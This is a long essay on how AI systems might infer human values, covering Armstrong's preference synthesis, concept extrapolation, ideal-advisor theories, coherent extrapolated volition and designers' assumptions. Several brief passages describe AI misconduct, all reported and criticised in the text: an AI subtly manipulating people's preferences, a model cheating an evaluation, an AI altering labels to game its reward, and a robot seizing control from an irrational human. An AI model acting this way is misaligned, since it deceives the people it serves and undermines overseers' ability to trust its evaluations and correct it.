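Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, challenged Armstrong's suggestion that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all worlds. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He considers this a very hard philosophical problem and doubts that standard techniques could solve it. He would rather understand how people reason philosophically, and then teach an AI to do it.

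Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to symbol grounding, an earlier step in the procedure, and agreed that machine learning cannot yet handle it. The problem is no easier at that step, because his approach to grounding relies on features that go together in normal human experience. Speech, brains, pain behaviour and consciousness nearly always occur together in people, so an observer can ground the concept without knowing which of them matters. Dai's question is about systems that have only some of these features.

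The sorting robot faces a version of this problem when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or put them in a spare bin, and all three responses fit its earlier preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that human values are contradictory, changeable, open to manipulation and underdefined, and that only the last is hard to deal with. If an elected leader starts to behave like an authoritarian, people may not know whether to treat this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary politics, which they should oppose by democratic means. A procedure can't find their preference about the new case because they don't have one. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, but that we need not avoid every hugely transformed future.

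### Doubts about the form of the answer

Another commenter agreed that we need some formal way to combine preferences, but doubted that the result should be a utility function. Some of our preferences are about how a decision is made. For example, we might want a robot to accept correction, and have a test that scores how it makes decisions. To include that test in a utility function, a designer would have to translate ways of deciding into states of the world and the test's scores into utility, and each translation could introduce mistakes.

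*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises utility functions for neglecting the possibility that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in nursing against one in music, and still cannot when either one pays $100 more. If the careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have broken the tie. A utility function has to give one career a higher value or give both the same value, so it cannot represent this person's preferences.

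Armstrong gives practical reasons for using a utility function. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argues that agents with other kinds of preferences lose value for no benefit, and that people who learn to modify their own minds will come under pressure to become consistent. He would rather settle on something stable now than let preferences drift towards stability in a direction nobody controls.

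*Why Not Subagents?* makes a related argument with two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza. David gives mushroom 1 point, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John gives them 2, 3 and 1. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. If each can veto a swap, David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni, and John blocks one from mushroom to anchovy. But if both offers are equally likely, they do better on average by agreeing beforehand to accept both, because each loses one point in one case and gains two in the other. With that agreement, they behave as if they ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

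The argument depends on the friends vetoing any swap that leaves them worse off at that moment. A pair who planned further ahead might avoid the losses without ranking everything. And even if people tend to fill the gaps in their preferences, the argument does not show that a sum of weighted comparisons would fill them as the person would. The person choosing between nursing and music might care about making that choice themselves.

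Developers of language models have the same difficulty when they train a reward model on people's choices. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* explains that a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies using a single score if preferences meet conditions such as completeness and transitivity. It concludes that the preferences of people who rate models' answers meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift and depend on framing. Developers use a single score anyway without comment, whereas Armstrong's procedure at least makes this step explicit.

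### Whether there is anything to check the result against

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner objects that people would design too much of the procedure by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features and reasoning steps, but large models with few hand-designed parts eventually did better. Steiner suspects that extracting partial preferences is much of the difficulty, and that an AI would already need a good general understanding of people to do it. He also distrusts what people say about how to combine their preferences, because some of it would be disastrous if an AI acted on it.

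In a comment on the agenda, Steiner concluded more radically that people, not being idealized agents, have preferences only relative to some way of modelling them. Once a designer has chosen a model and a procedure, he argued, there are no "actual preferences" left for an AI to check its answer against, and it can only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was partly why he spoke of synthesizing or constructing the utility function rather than learning it. When Steiner worried about how this would sound to the public, Armstrong suggested saying that people do not have actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

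The suggested wording concedes less than Steiner's point requires, because an approximation has to approximate something. The partial preferences can serve as that target up to a point. If the person directly ranked A above B and the result ranks B above A, that is evidence against the result. But the partial preferences can't serve as the target where they conflict or where the procedure goes beyond them. In the illustration, the person's answers did not settle whether two visits are worth 1.67 or 2.50. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what people want could reply that the person might find out by living in the village for a year, but Armstrong would treat their later preferences as evidence, not as the definition.

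Because people tend to reject values that a machine assigns to them, Armstrong suggests involving them in constructing the utility function and refining it through further interaction. He also writes that if the result seems safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change their minds instead, and pointed out that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel more.

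Manipulation would also undermine the procedure's safeguards. One-step hypotheticals are meant to stop the questioner from creating the preferences it records. If an AI could later steer people towards its answer, their agreement would be no evidence that the answer was adequate, and a mistake in the weights would be harder to detect. Involving people openly carries some of the same risk, since conversation can shift values, but it at least lets them object.

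### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong later marked the formal definition in *Toy model piece #1* as obsolete, and in *Toy model #6* he made rationality an explicit part of resolving conflicts between partial preferences. By 2022, he was working at Aligned AI on the step that Dai had questioned. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a model *splinters* when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. *Concept extrapolation* means extending those concepts to the new situation.

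One example uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI rewarded for happy pictures doesn't need to distinguish the smile from the word. If it learns to change the printed words, it can produce pictures of unsmiling people marked "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the two features no longer occur together and to generate a candidate goal for each. He thinks that including the right goal among the candidates is one of the biggest challenges, and he treats asking a human to choose between them as a stopgap for current systems.

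A more cautious way to combine the candidates is to penalise futures that score very low on any of them, for instance by adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one future scores 10 on both candidates, and another scores 100 on one and 0.1 on the other. Simple addition favours the second future, by 100.1 to 20. Adding logarithms is equivalent to comparing products, so it favours the first, by 100 to 10.

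Filan pointed out that averaging candidate preferences fails when they are opposites. Everything he has done so far fits both wanting a high bank balance and wanting a high balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Once the record reached that length, an AI that averaged the two would conclude that he does not care about his balance at all.

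Armstrong accepted that cautious combination does not work for directly opposed values, and called it a placeholder. He would ignore sudden reversals in a person's values unless something in their life suggested one. He justified this partly by simplicity, though he did not want to rely on that too much, and partly because human values do not generally change that way. People would also say that they do not want their values to flip, but he acknowledged that such statements are evidence only if we make assumptions about how what people say relates to what they value. Extrapolation therefore still depends on the self-report assumption, or something like it.

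*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a simple video game. During training, the coin that ends each level is always at the far right, so agents usually learn to run right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. The paper's agent, ACE, can solve this problem, which is a useful demonstration that software can extend a goal correctly from ambiguous training. But the game's designers know that the coin is the goal, whereas Armstrong holds that there is no "true essence of human value" to compare an extrapolated value with.

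How values extend to new situations was still an open question in 2026. A commenter on *Value generalisation 2*, a post from that year, described a scenario where a language model understands human concepts fairly well after its initial training, but later training for success at tasks alters those concepts and gives it unintended goals. The commenter thought current models already pursued success in the narrowest sense, and cited one that cheated so much that the evaluation organisation METR could not assess it. If the commenter is right, a model could list the right extrapolation of a person's values and still act on a different one.

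## What a fully informed version of the person would want

Armstrong's procedure starts from comparisons people already make and corrects their false beliefs along the way. Many philosophers put the correction first, holding that what is good for someone depends on what they would want under better conditions, usually with full information. This approach, called *idealization*, is appealing because people's desires can rest on ignorance. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though the marriage would be a failure, and someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, though they would love it. The normative assumption is that R ranks options as the person would if they knew what each was like.

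### From the informed self to the advisor

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at times when doing so could affect the desire. A desire that survives this exposure to facts and logic is rational. Someone who wants to be a surgeon only because they think surgeons work short hours would probably lose the desire once they pictured the real hours. On a *full-information account* like this, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant.

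This account goes wrong when the good thing is information. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for this person, but their informed self already knows it and has no wish to look it up. The account therefore implies that looking it up would do them no good.

In 1986 Peter Railton avoided the problem with what philosophers now call an *ideal-advisor account*. He imagines giving a person complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to their ends. He asks what this informed self would want the actual self to want, if the informed self were in the actual self's position. The informed film-goer would want their uninformed self to check the film times.

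Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because his informed self has this wish, and that the same facts explain why the informed self would have it.

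Bernheim and Rangel would exclude Lonnie's order because he misunderstood his options. An ideal advisor would also replace it with what a fully informed Lonnie would choose for him.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published a related criticism the following year. Both doubted that one mind could know what all the lives open to a person would be like. Sobel's argument runs roughly as follows:

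1. The informed self has to compare every life the person could lead.
2. Nobody can judge some lives accurately without living them.
3. Living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another as they otherwise would have.
4. An informed self who lived the lives in turn and remembered them all would therefore misjudge the later ones.
5. An informed self who forgot each life before starting the next, and recovered all the memories at the end, would have to judge each life from a point of view very different from the one they had while living it.
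6. So there may be no standpoint from which one mind can make the comparison.

Sobel illustrates the third step with first kisses. A person who has already kissed several people can no longer find out what kissing someone else would have been like as their very first kiss. He adds that recovering so many memories might drive the informed self mad.

A defender can reject the second step in many cases. A person can know that ten years in prison for someone else's crime would be worse than ten years at home without living through both. A defender can also ask for less accuracy, because a helper choosing between two jobs for someone needs only a fair idea of two lives, not a perfect ranking of millions. These replies work for large differences between lives, but choosing between two good and very different careers may require experience of both. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire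 accounts the most plausible available, although he had not answered every objection to them.

Even if the comparison is possible, the informed self at thirty may give different advice from the informed self at sixty. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade with one another like members of a parliament. Members wouldn't have to live every life or lose any memories, but without experiencing the other lives they may misjudge how good their own are by comparison. Somebody also has to choose the members. If most possible paths would drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

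### Telling the same facts in different ways

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same information can affect a person's desires differently depending on how they represent it. A patient might accept an operation after reading that 90 in 100 patients recover, but refuse it after watching a film about one who did not. Brandt asks for vivid information, which favours the film even though it represents the odds badly.

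If the informed self took in the facts in every form, the order might affect what it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's wish to become a nurse has strength 8 and their wish to become a teacher has strength 7. Working night shifts would halve the wish to be a nurse, and getting to know patients would add 4 to it. If the night shifts come first, that wish ends at 8/2 + 4 = 8, and nursing wins. If the patients come first, it ends at (8 + 4)/2 = 6, and teaching wins. Ten such experiences could come in 3,628,800 orders.

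Railton saw that his account might not give definite answers. He suggested that we can often say how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that a long series of small changes could lead to full information. This would give a definite answer if the order of the changes didn't matter, but he called that a big "if". A designer could accept only the conclusions that hold in every order. This seems reasonable, though it may not settle the choice between nursing and teaching.

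### An advisor with other concerns

Kurt Norlin, in a review of Rosati's paper, explains why a person might not care what their ideal advisor thinks. For example, someone might freely point out their friends' faults without noticing the discomfort this causes. To understand that discomfort, the advisor needs emotional capacities the person may lack. The advisor may then care about things the person doesn't, but Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about.

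Sobel's 1994 paper raises the opposite worry, that the advisor may not care about the person. Used to perfect knowledge and understanding, the advisor might see the actual self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that it would be better off dead. Railton's wording helps with indifference, because the advisor has to imagine taking the person's place. It helps less with contempt, since the advisor may find that prospect unbearable. Railton concedes that an informed self may be psychologically unable to set its own present desires aside, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them. The parliament has the same difficulty, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge.

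Sobel later defended informed desires against the charge that they are alien to the person. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream has a real connection to it before tasting it, and visitors to a town who ask the locals about restaurants don't feel that the answers threaten who they are. These are good examples of missing information, but neither involves an advisor with a different emotional make-up, which is the case that troubled Rosati.

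### Why idealize at all?

Most of these philosophers think that a person's desires are what make things good for that person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who believes this should look beyond people's actual desires. He compares idealizing a person to charging the batteries in a watch. We charge them because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the batteries wouldn't matter. Enoch grants that informed desires give more believable answers than actual ones, but he thinks it is ad hoc to adjust a theory until its answers look right.

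Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. They have good reason to do this even if they have no idea which flavour will win, because they want each reaction to be to the flavour itself and not to a lingering taste such as toothpaste. Similarly, only an informed desire is for the option as it is, rather than as the person falsely imagines it.

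Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes a third position, arguing that subjectivism requires idealization, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

Sobel's reply seems right, but it only justifies giving people a more accurate picture of their options, not making the informed self more patient or strong-willed. Enoch also allows an exception for philosophers who openly revise the ordinary idea of what is good for someone. Armstrong's view that a normative assumption defines a person's values seems to revise that idea, so a designer who shares it can probably idealize without inconsistency. They would still have to explain why they chose one idealization over another.

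### Predicting the informed choice

A commenter on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88 described how a machine might work out what an informed person would choose. In the commenter's example, someone is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of their decisions predicts that they will drink it. But if the model keeps values and beliefs separate, the machine can replace the person's beliefs with its own, run the model again, and find that the person would rather have water. The commenter expected the separation to be difficult, because an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

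Separating beliefs from values is a large part of choosing a decomposition, and different separations can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose someone buys a $4 pill for back pain each month. They might think it has a 50% chance of working and value relief at $10, or think it has a 10% chance and value relief at $50. Either way, the pill is worth $5 to them, so they buy it. If the true chance is 20%, the pill is worth $2 on the first reading and $10 on the second, so the informed person would stop buying it on the first reading and keep buying it on the second.

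In this case an observer could tell the person the odds. The person's policy already includes what they would do after a doctor explained the odds, so complete knowledge of the policy would settle the informed choice for any correction that a real person could receive and believe. The observer would need a model only to predict that choice in advance. Railton's full information is different. No human brain could hold it and no situation in the policy corresponds to it, so the designer has to decide what to change in the person and what to keep.

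Information also doesn't correct some errors. It corrects Lonnie's, which is a false belief, but people often give in to temptation even when they know all the facts. Suppose someone smokes every day, says they want to quit, and already understands everything relevant about smoking. The table lists again the four readings of this person from the start of the subject.

| Reading | Informed, planning as before | Informed, planning perfectly |
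|---|---|---|
| Willing: values smoking | Smokes | Smokes |
| Tempted: values quitting, gives in to craving | Smokes | Quits |
| Contrary: values quitting, does the opposite | Smokes | Quits |
| Habitual: values neither | Smokes | Has no preference |

If the idealization adds only information, all four readings agree, but a lapse then counts as what the person values. Brandt would hope that picturing the facts often enough would weaken the craving, but if it didn't, the craving would pass his test. Railton's informed self also chooses means to ends perfectly, which is closer to the last column, where the readings disagree and the smoker's behaviour can't show which is right.

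The same is true of the sign reversal. If only beliefs change, a reading and its reversal still predict the same informed choice, because the reversals of planner and reward cancel out. If the idealization also repairs the planner, the two readings give opposite advice. The reversed reading of a competent person attributes the worst possible planner to them, and once that planner is repaired, the ideal advisor would recommend the opposite of what the person wants. Another assumption, such as rough competence, has to exclude the reversed reading before anyone consults an advisor.

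Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, finds a similar gap concerning what people value for its own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is also miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that we can't tell whether David's informed self would want him to go unless we already know that music is good for him in itself. Knowing that he is a fan isn't enough, because some fans only like the atmosphere at concerts. Railton could reply that there is a fact about what David's informed self would want, whether or not anyone knows it. This may save the theory, but it doesn't help a machine that has to make the prediction. The machine could instead mention the festival and let David decide.

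### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed idealization as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. In an extended sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is what the volitions of humanity would agree on under several conditions.

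| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred would ask for box B |
| We thought faster | People would find better plans, and reason better in general |
| We were more as we wish to be | The AI takes account of changes people would make in themselves |
| We had grown up further together | People would go on influencing one another and developing morally |
| The results converge | Where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI leaves options open |
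| Our wishes cohere | A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one held by 60% |
| We approve of the method | People's wishes also govern which desires count, and can replace the procedure altogether |

A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Under its version, the AI would act only on what most people would want after this extrapolation. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings.

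CEV therefore covers errors that more information would not correct. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of his volition. Yudkowsky reaches this conclusion by supposing that we can look inside Fred's mind and see which of his attitudes he endorses. This assumes that we know what Fred's brain states mean and which of his wishes have authority over the rest, and both are hard to establish about a real person.

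Yudkowsky was wary of extrapolating too far. He thought that people helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. An AI could go further, but he wanted it to be slower to act on a distant future self's positive wishes than on its warnings. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand, would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

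Because the extrapolated people can revise the procedure, the result may depend on where it starts. As an invented example, let x be the weight that a procedure gives to people's principles as opposed to their feelings, from 0 to 1. Suppose that people extrapolated with weight x would choose

3x² − 2x³

as the weight for the next round. Starting at 0.4, the weight falls to 0.35, then 0.28, and eventually approaches 0. Starting at 0.6, it rises to 0.65, then 0.72, and approaches 1. Both end points are stable, and the people extrapolated at each would approve of the procedure that produced them. Asking them whether it was the right one could not settle the matter.

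Yudkowsky foresaw this possibility. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting points and end points to see whether one stood out as best. If several were acceptable by their own standards, he was content with any that led to "a Nice Place to Live". But recognising a nice place to live requires a standard, and the two groups of extrapolated people might not share one. He also considered appointing a person to review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the process, but warned that something about any good future would horrify people today.

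Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that CEV is a way to estimate what people value, whereas an ideal-advisor theory defines what they value and so must be right in every case. This weakens Sobel's objections, because an estimate can be useful without being perfect. It also answers Enoch, since idealizing makes sense if it helps us find out about something that doesn't depend on it. But then CEV needs some other account of what makes the estimate right or wrong.

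### Simulating the deliberation

No one can live through the years of reflection that CEV describes before an AI has to act, so the AI would have to simulate them. The AI-written moral profiles that *Beyond Value Elicitation* proposes would be a modest step toward simulating that reflection.

Researchers could test short steps of such a simulation by predicting what someone will choose after learning a particular fact, telling them the fact, and seeing what they choose. Long deliberations are harder to check, and errors can build up. If a simulation gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it gets all of twenty steps right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Errors would accumulate in the same way over Railton's long series of small changes in belief.

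The simulator's tendencies may also affect the result. If the simulator overestimates how rational people are, as GPT-4o did, the simulated person might reason their way out of a dislike of risk that the real person would keep. Several simulated versions of someone could agree because the same model produced them all. Using different models might not reveal the problem if they share the same tendencies, as the three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested seemed to.

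## Whether the assumptions put the designer's values in place of the person's

A person might object to a machine that infers their values by rules somebody else chose. The objection runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour does not determine which decomposition of it is right.
2. Any procedure that settles on one therefore uses a normative assumption that the behaviour did not select.
3. Different assumptions attribute different values to the same person.
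4. Somebody has to choose the assumption.
5. The values that the procedure attributes to the person therefore partly reflect whoever chose it.

The first two steps follow from the underdetermination result, which Armstrong and Mindermann compare to Hume's point that we cannot derive how things ought to be from any description of how they are. Kolmar (2026) similarly argues, in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, that it is "structurally impossible" to infer welfare from behaviour without assuming something about what people should value.

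The third step follows only in a weak form. For any reward function there is some assumption that selects it, but nobody would propose most of these assumptions. If all the serious proposals gave the same answer, it would hardly matter who chose between them, so the argument needs evidence that they disagree about real people. Some evidence already exists. Felt and remembered pain led to different conclusions about a longer colonoscopy, and engagement and self-reports led to different conclusions about political tweets.

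*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) shows that two principles favoured by many economists conflict in some cases. Let C(γ) be the ranking of options that a person's choices reveal in context γ, and B(γ) the ranking of what is best for them there. *Consumer sovereignty* requires C(γ) = B(γ) in every context. *Context-independence* requires B(γ) = B(γ′) whenever γ and γ′ differ only in ways the economist considers irrelevant. If the person's choices reveal different rankings in two such contexts, the economist must give up at least one of the principles.

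*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment whose interpretation depends on the designer's values rather than the person's. Students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. If we accept consumer sovereignty, a mug is worth more to people who already have one, but if we accept context-independence, at least one of the prices is a mistake and we don't know which.

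The fourth step holds even if there is a fact about which assumption is right, because somebody still has to decide what to build. Let F(π, A) be the reward function that a procedure infers from policy π under assumption A. The argument shows only that F depends on A. The designer's values would completely replace the person's only if F did not depend on π, so that the procedure inferred the same values for everyone. For example, a designer who trusts self-reports has made a judgement about evidence, but the person still supplies the reports.

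### What the designer brings in

Designers can bring in a view about what makes something a preference, such as the view that people's preferences are the ones they endorse. They can also bring in views about what counts as an error and about what is good for people, whether or not those people want it.

An assumption about a person's errors can give a machine a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational human.

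Infante and colleagues discuss an example from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt and colleagues hold that people should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. They therefore fit a model that allows for the patient distorting probabilities and giving losses extra weight, then remove both tendencies before advising the doctor.

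Suppose a treatment is equally likely to add six healthy years to a patient's life or to take away four, and, judging by the survey, this patient counts losses double (these figures are invented). By the patient's own weights, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = −1, so the doctor should withhold it. With the correction, which counts losses only once, it is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the doctor should go ahead. Going ahead is right only if the patient's dread of loss is a bias rather than part of what they care about, and the doctor cannot ask the patient which it is.

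A view about what is good for people can also be mistaken for a view about what errors they make. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev note that much research on choices over time assumes that people would like to be more patient. They think this assumption probably reflects the economists' own preferences.

### A contested case

Suppose a woman fasts from dawn to sunset for a month every year. By mid-afternoon she is hungry and short-tempered, and on two days this year she ate early and regretted it. She says she fasts out of devotion and that hunger is part of the point. Some people who know her believe this. Others think she fasts because her family and neighbours do, and that she would be happier if she stopped.

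| Assumption | What it mainly brings in | What it implies about the fast |
|---|---|---|
| A list of known biases | A view about error | She values it, unless conformity is on the list |
| Rough competence | A view about error | She values it, because she nearly always does it |
| Shared judgments of mistakes | A view about error | Depends on whether the judges come from a community that fasts |
| Trusting easy choices | A view about error | Depends on whether it is easier to choose well before or during the hunger |
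| Self-reports | A view about preferences | She values it |
| Regret | A view about preferences | She values it, because she is sorry about eating and not about fasting |
| Brain signals of wanting | A view about preferences | In the afternoon, she values food more |
| Meta-preferences | A view about preferences | She values it, if she endorses her devotion |
| Adding up how each moment feels | A view about what is good for people | It is bad for her, unless the good moments outweigh the hunger |
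| Combining partial preferences | All three | Depends on the weights of devotion, comfort and belonging |
| A fully informed advisor | A view about error | Depends on whether her religious beliefs are true |

The known-reward assumption does not fit neatly into the table because the observer supplies part of R directly. An observer who treats devotion as her known goal has settled the question before looking at her behaviour.

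Conformity does appear on at least one such list. Infante and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who includes it, along with inertia and short-sightedness, among the flaws in decision-making that make preferences a poor guide to welfare. How designers used this list would depend on their own views. A designer who sees religion mainly as social pressure might treat the fast as conformity, while a designer who fasts probably would not.

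A fully informed advisor would know whether God exists and wants the person to fast. If the designer supplies the answer, the designer's religion, or lack of one, replaces hers. If the advisor keeps her belief whether or not it is true, the advisor is not fully informed, and it becomes harder to answer Enoch's question of why we should idealize at all.

So the charge that designers put their own values in place of the person's is strong against the informed advisor and against any list that a designer can interpret to include the fast. It is weaker against self-reports, regret and meta-preferences, because designers with very different views of religion would get the same answer from them. But the designers' agreement is not strong evidence that the answer is correct, because a woman who had absorbed her community's expectations might say, regret and endorse the same things as one who had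 not.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest limiting what designers may conclude by a principle they call *normative individualism*. It holds that one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it in some context. If the woman would keep the fast in every context, even living alone in a country where nobody would know, designers could not conclude that she would be better off giving it up. If she would give it up in even one context, the principle does not settle whether she would be better off doing so.

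### Replies and their costs

Designers can rightly reply that all inference starts from assumptions, but usually the evidence eventually outweighs them. Suppose two people disagree about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. One starts at ten to one in favour of the biased coin and the other at ten to one against. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, their odds in favour of the biased coin are about 5.6 billion to one and 56 million to one respectively, so their initial disagreement no longer matters. But two designers who start equally far apart on whether the woman fasts out of devotion will stay that far apart even after watching her for a lifetime, if both explanations predict the same behaviour.

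A second reply is that people constantly make such assumptions about each other, and we don't usually accuse our friends of replacing our values with theirs. But a friend who wrongly thinks the woman is merely conforming is wrong about one person, who can argue back and has other friends, while a widely used assistant that makes the same mistake will be wrong about everyone like her at once.

The designer could instead take the assumption from the person. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe an approach by the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, in which an economist acts as a client's consultant. The economist openly treats the model of the client's welfare as the economist's own prior belief, and the client agrees to take advice on that basis. This seems fair if the client understands the model, but it would not help the unconscious patient. If the person has not stated an assumption,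 the designer has to infer it from their behaviour and so faces the original problem again.

Taking the assumption from the community avoids relying on a single designer, but it can hurt minorities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of people who label harmful content. If most of them do not notice certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgment will miss them too. One remedy is to give more weight to the people the harm affects most, but somebody then has to decide who they are, which is difficult when people disagree about whether there is any harm.

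### Acting only where assumptions agree

A system could also use several assumptions at once and act only when they all allow it. If the assumptions yield reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, the system takes action a instead of a default d only if

Rᵢ(a) ≥ Rᵢ(d) for every i.

The table applies this rule to three things a helper could do for the woman who fasts. The invented figures show how much better or worse each would be than doing nothing.

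| Action | If she fasts out of devotion | If she fasts from social pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a good evening meal | +2 | +2 |
| Keep snacks out of sight during the day | +3 | −1 |
| Try to talk her out of fasting | −10 | +4 |

The rule allows only the meal. This seems sensible, because the helper does some good without taking sides. The rule also needs no common scale, since it compares a with d separately under each reward function.

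A system that remained uncertain and maximised expected value could do more. If it gave devotion a probability of 80% and could take only one action, it would hide the snacks, because hiding them scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 and the meal scores 2. But this requires probabilities and a common scale, which behaviour does not provide. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Yet multiplying the last column by 20 changes the score for hiding the snacks from 2.2 to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6.

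Requiring agreement also has a serious drawback, because each further assumption can only reduce what the system may do. Suppose the set includes a reward function R and its sign reversal −R. The system may then act only if R(a) ≥ R(d) and −R(a) ≥ −R(d), which means R(a) = R(d), so acting must make no difference according to R. Somebody therefore has to exclude some readings before the system can do anything useful. Almost nobody would mind losing the sign reversal, but many people would object to excluding the reading on which she fasts because of social pressure.

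The rule also favours the default, and sometimes no default is neutral. Infante and colleagues discuss an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for designing choices so that people choose better. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, so she influences them whichever order she picks. A designer who decides what an app shows first is in the same position.

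Finally, people could contest the assumption, provided they know what it is. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that economists should state their values openly, since they have no simple way to identify when they can just defer to people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to training methods that make some of these judgements explicit. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and in a collective version members of the public help write them. Written principles are easier to dispute than the numbers inside a reward model, but a principle such as "be helpful" does not specify how to tell a user's values from their mistakes.

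The right to object also has to work independently of the inference. If the system treats the woman's protest that she is not merely conforming only as evidence, it could explain the protest away. She needs to be able to overrule its conclusion, even though this means the system will sometimes defer to people who are mistaken about themselves.

### Doubts about the inner rational agent

All of these replies assume that a person has a consistent set of values once we remove the errors. Infante and colleagues, including the economist Robert Sugden, doubt this. They criticise *preference purification*, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly. They argue that this approach pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its supporters do not explain how this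 inner agent reasons.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden ask us to imagine Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends partly on how prominently the staff display it. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. These abilities don't imply that the position of the cream cake would make no difference to him. He may know everything about cake and fruit, have no decisive reason to prefer either, and take whichever is displayed more prominently. In that case, removing Joe's errors of reasoning would not reveal a stable preference, and a designer who wanted one would have to invent it.

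Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies in some markets sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complex tariffs often pay more than they need to. These options can be ranked by price, whatever the customer thinks, but there is no similar way to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

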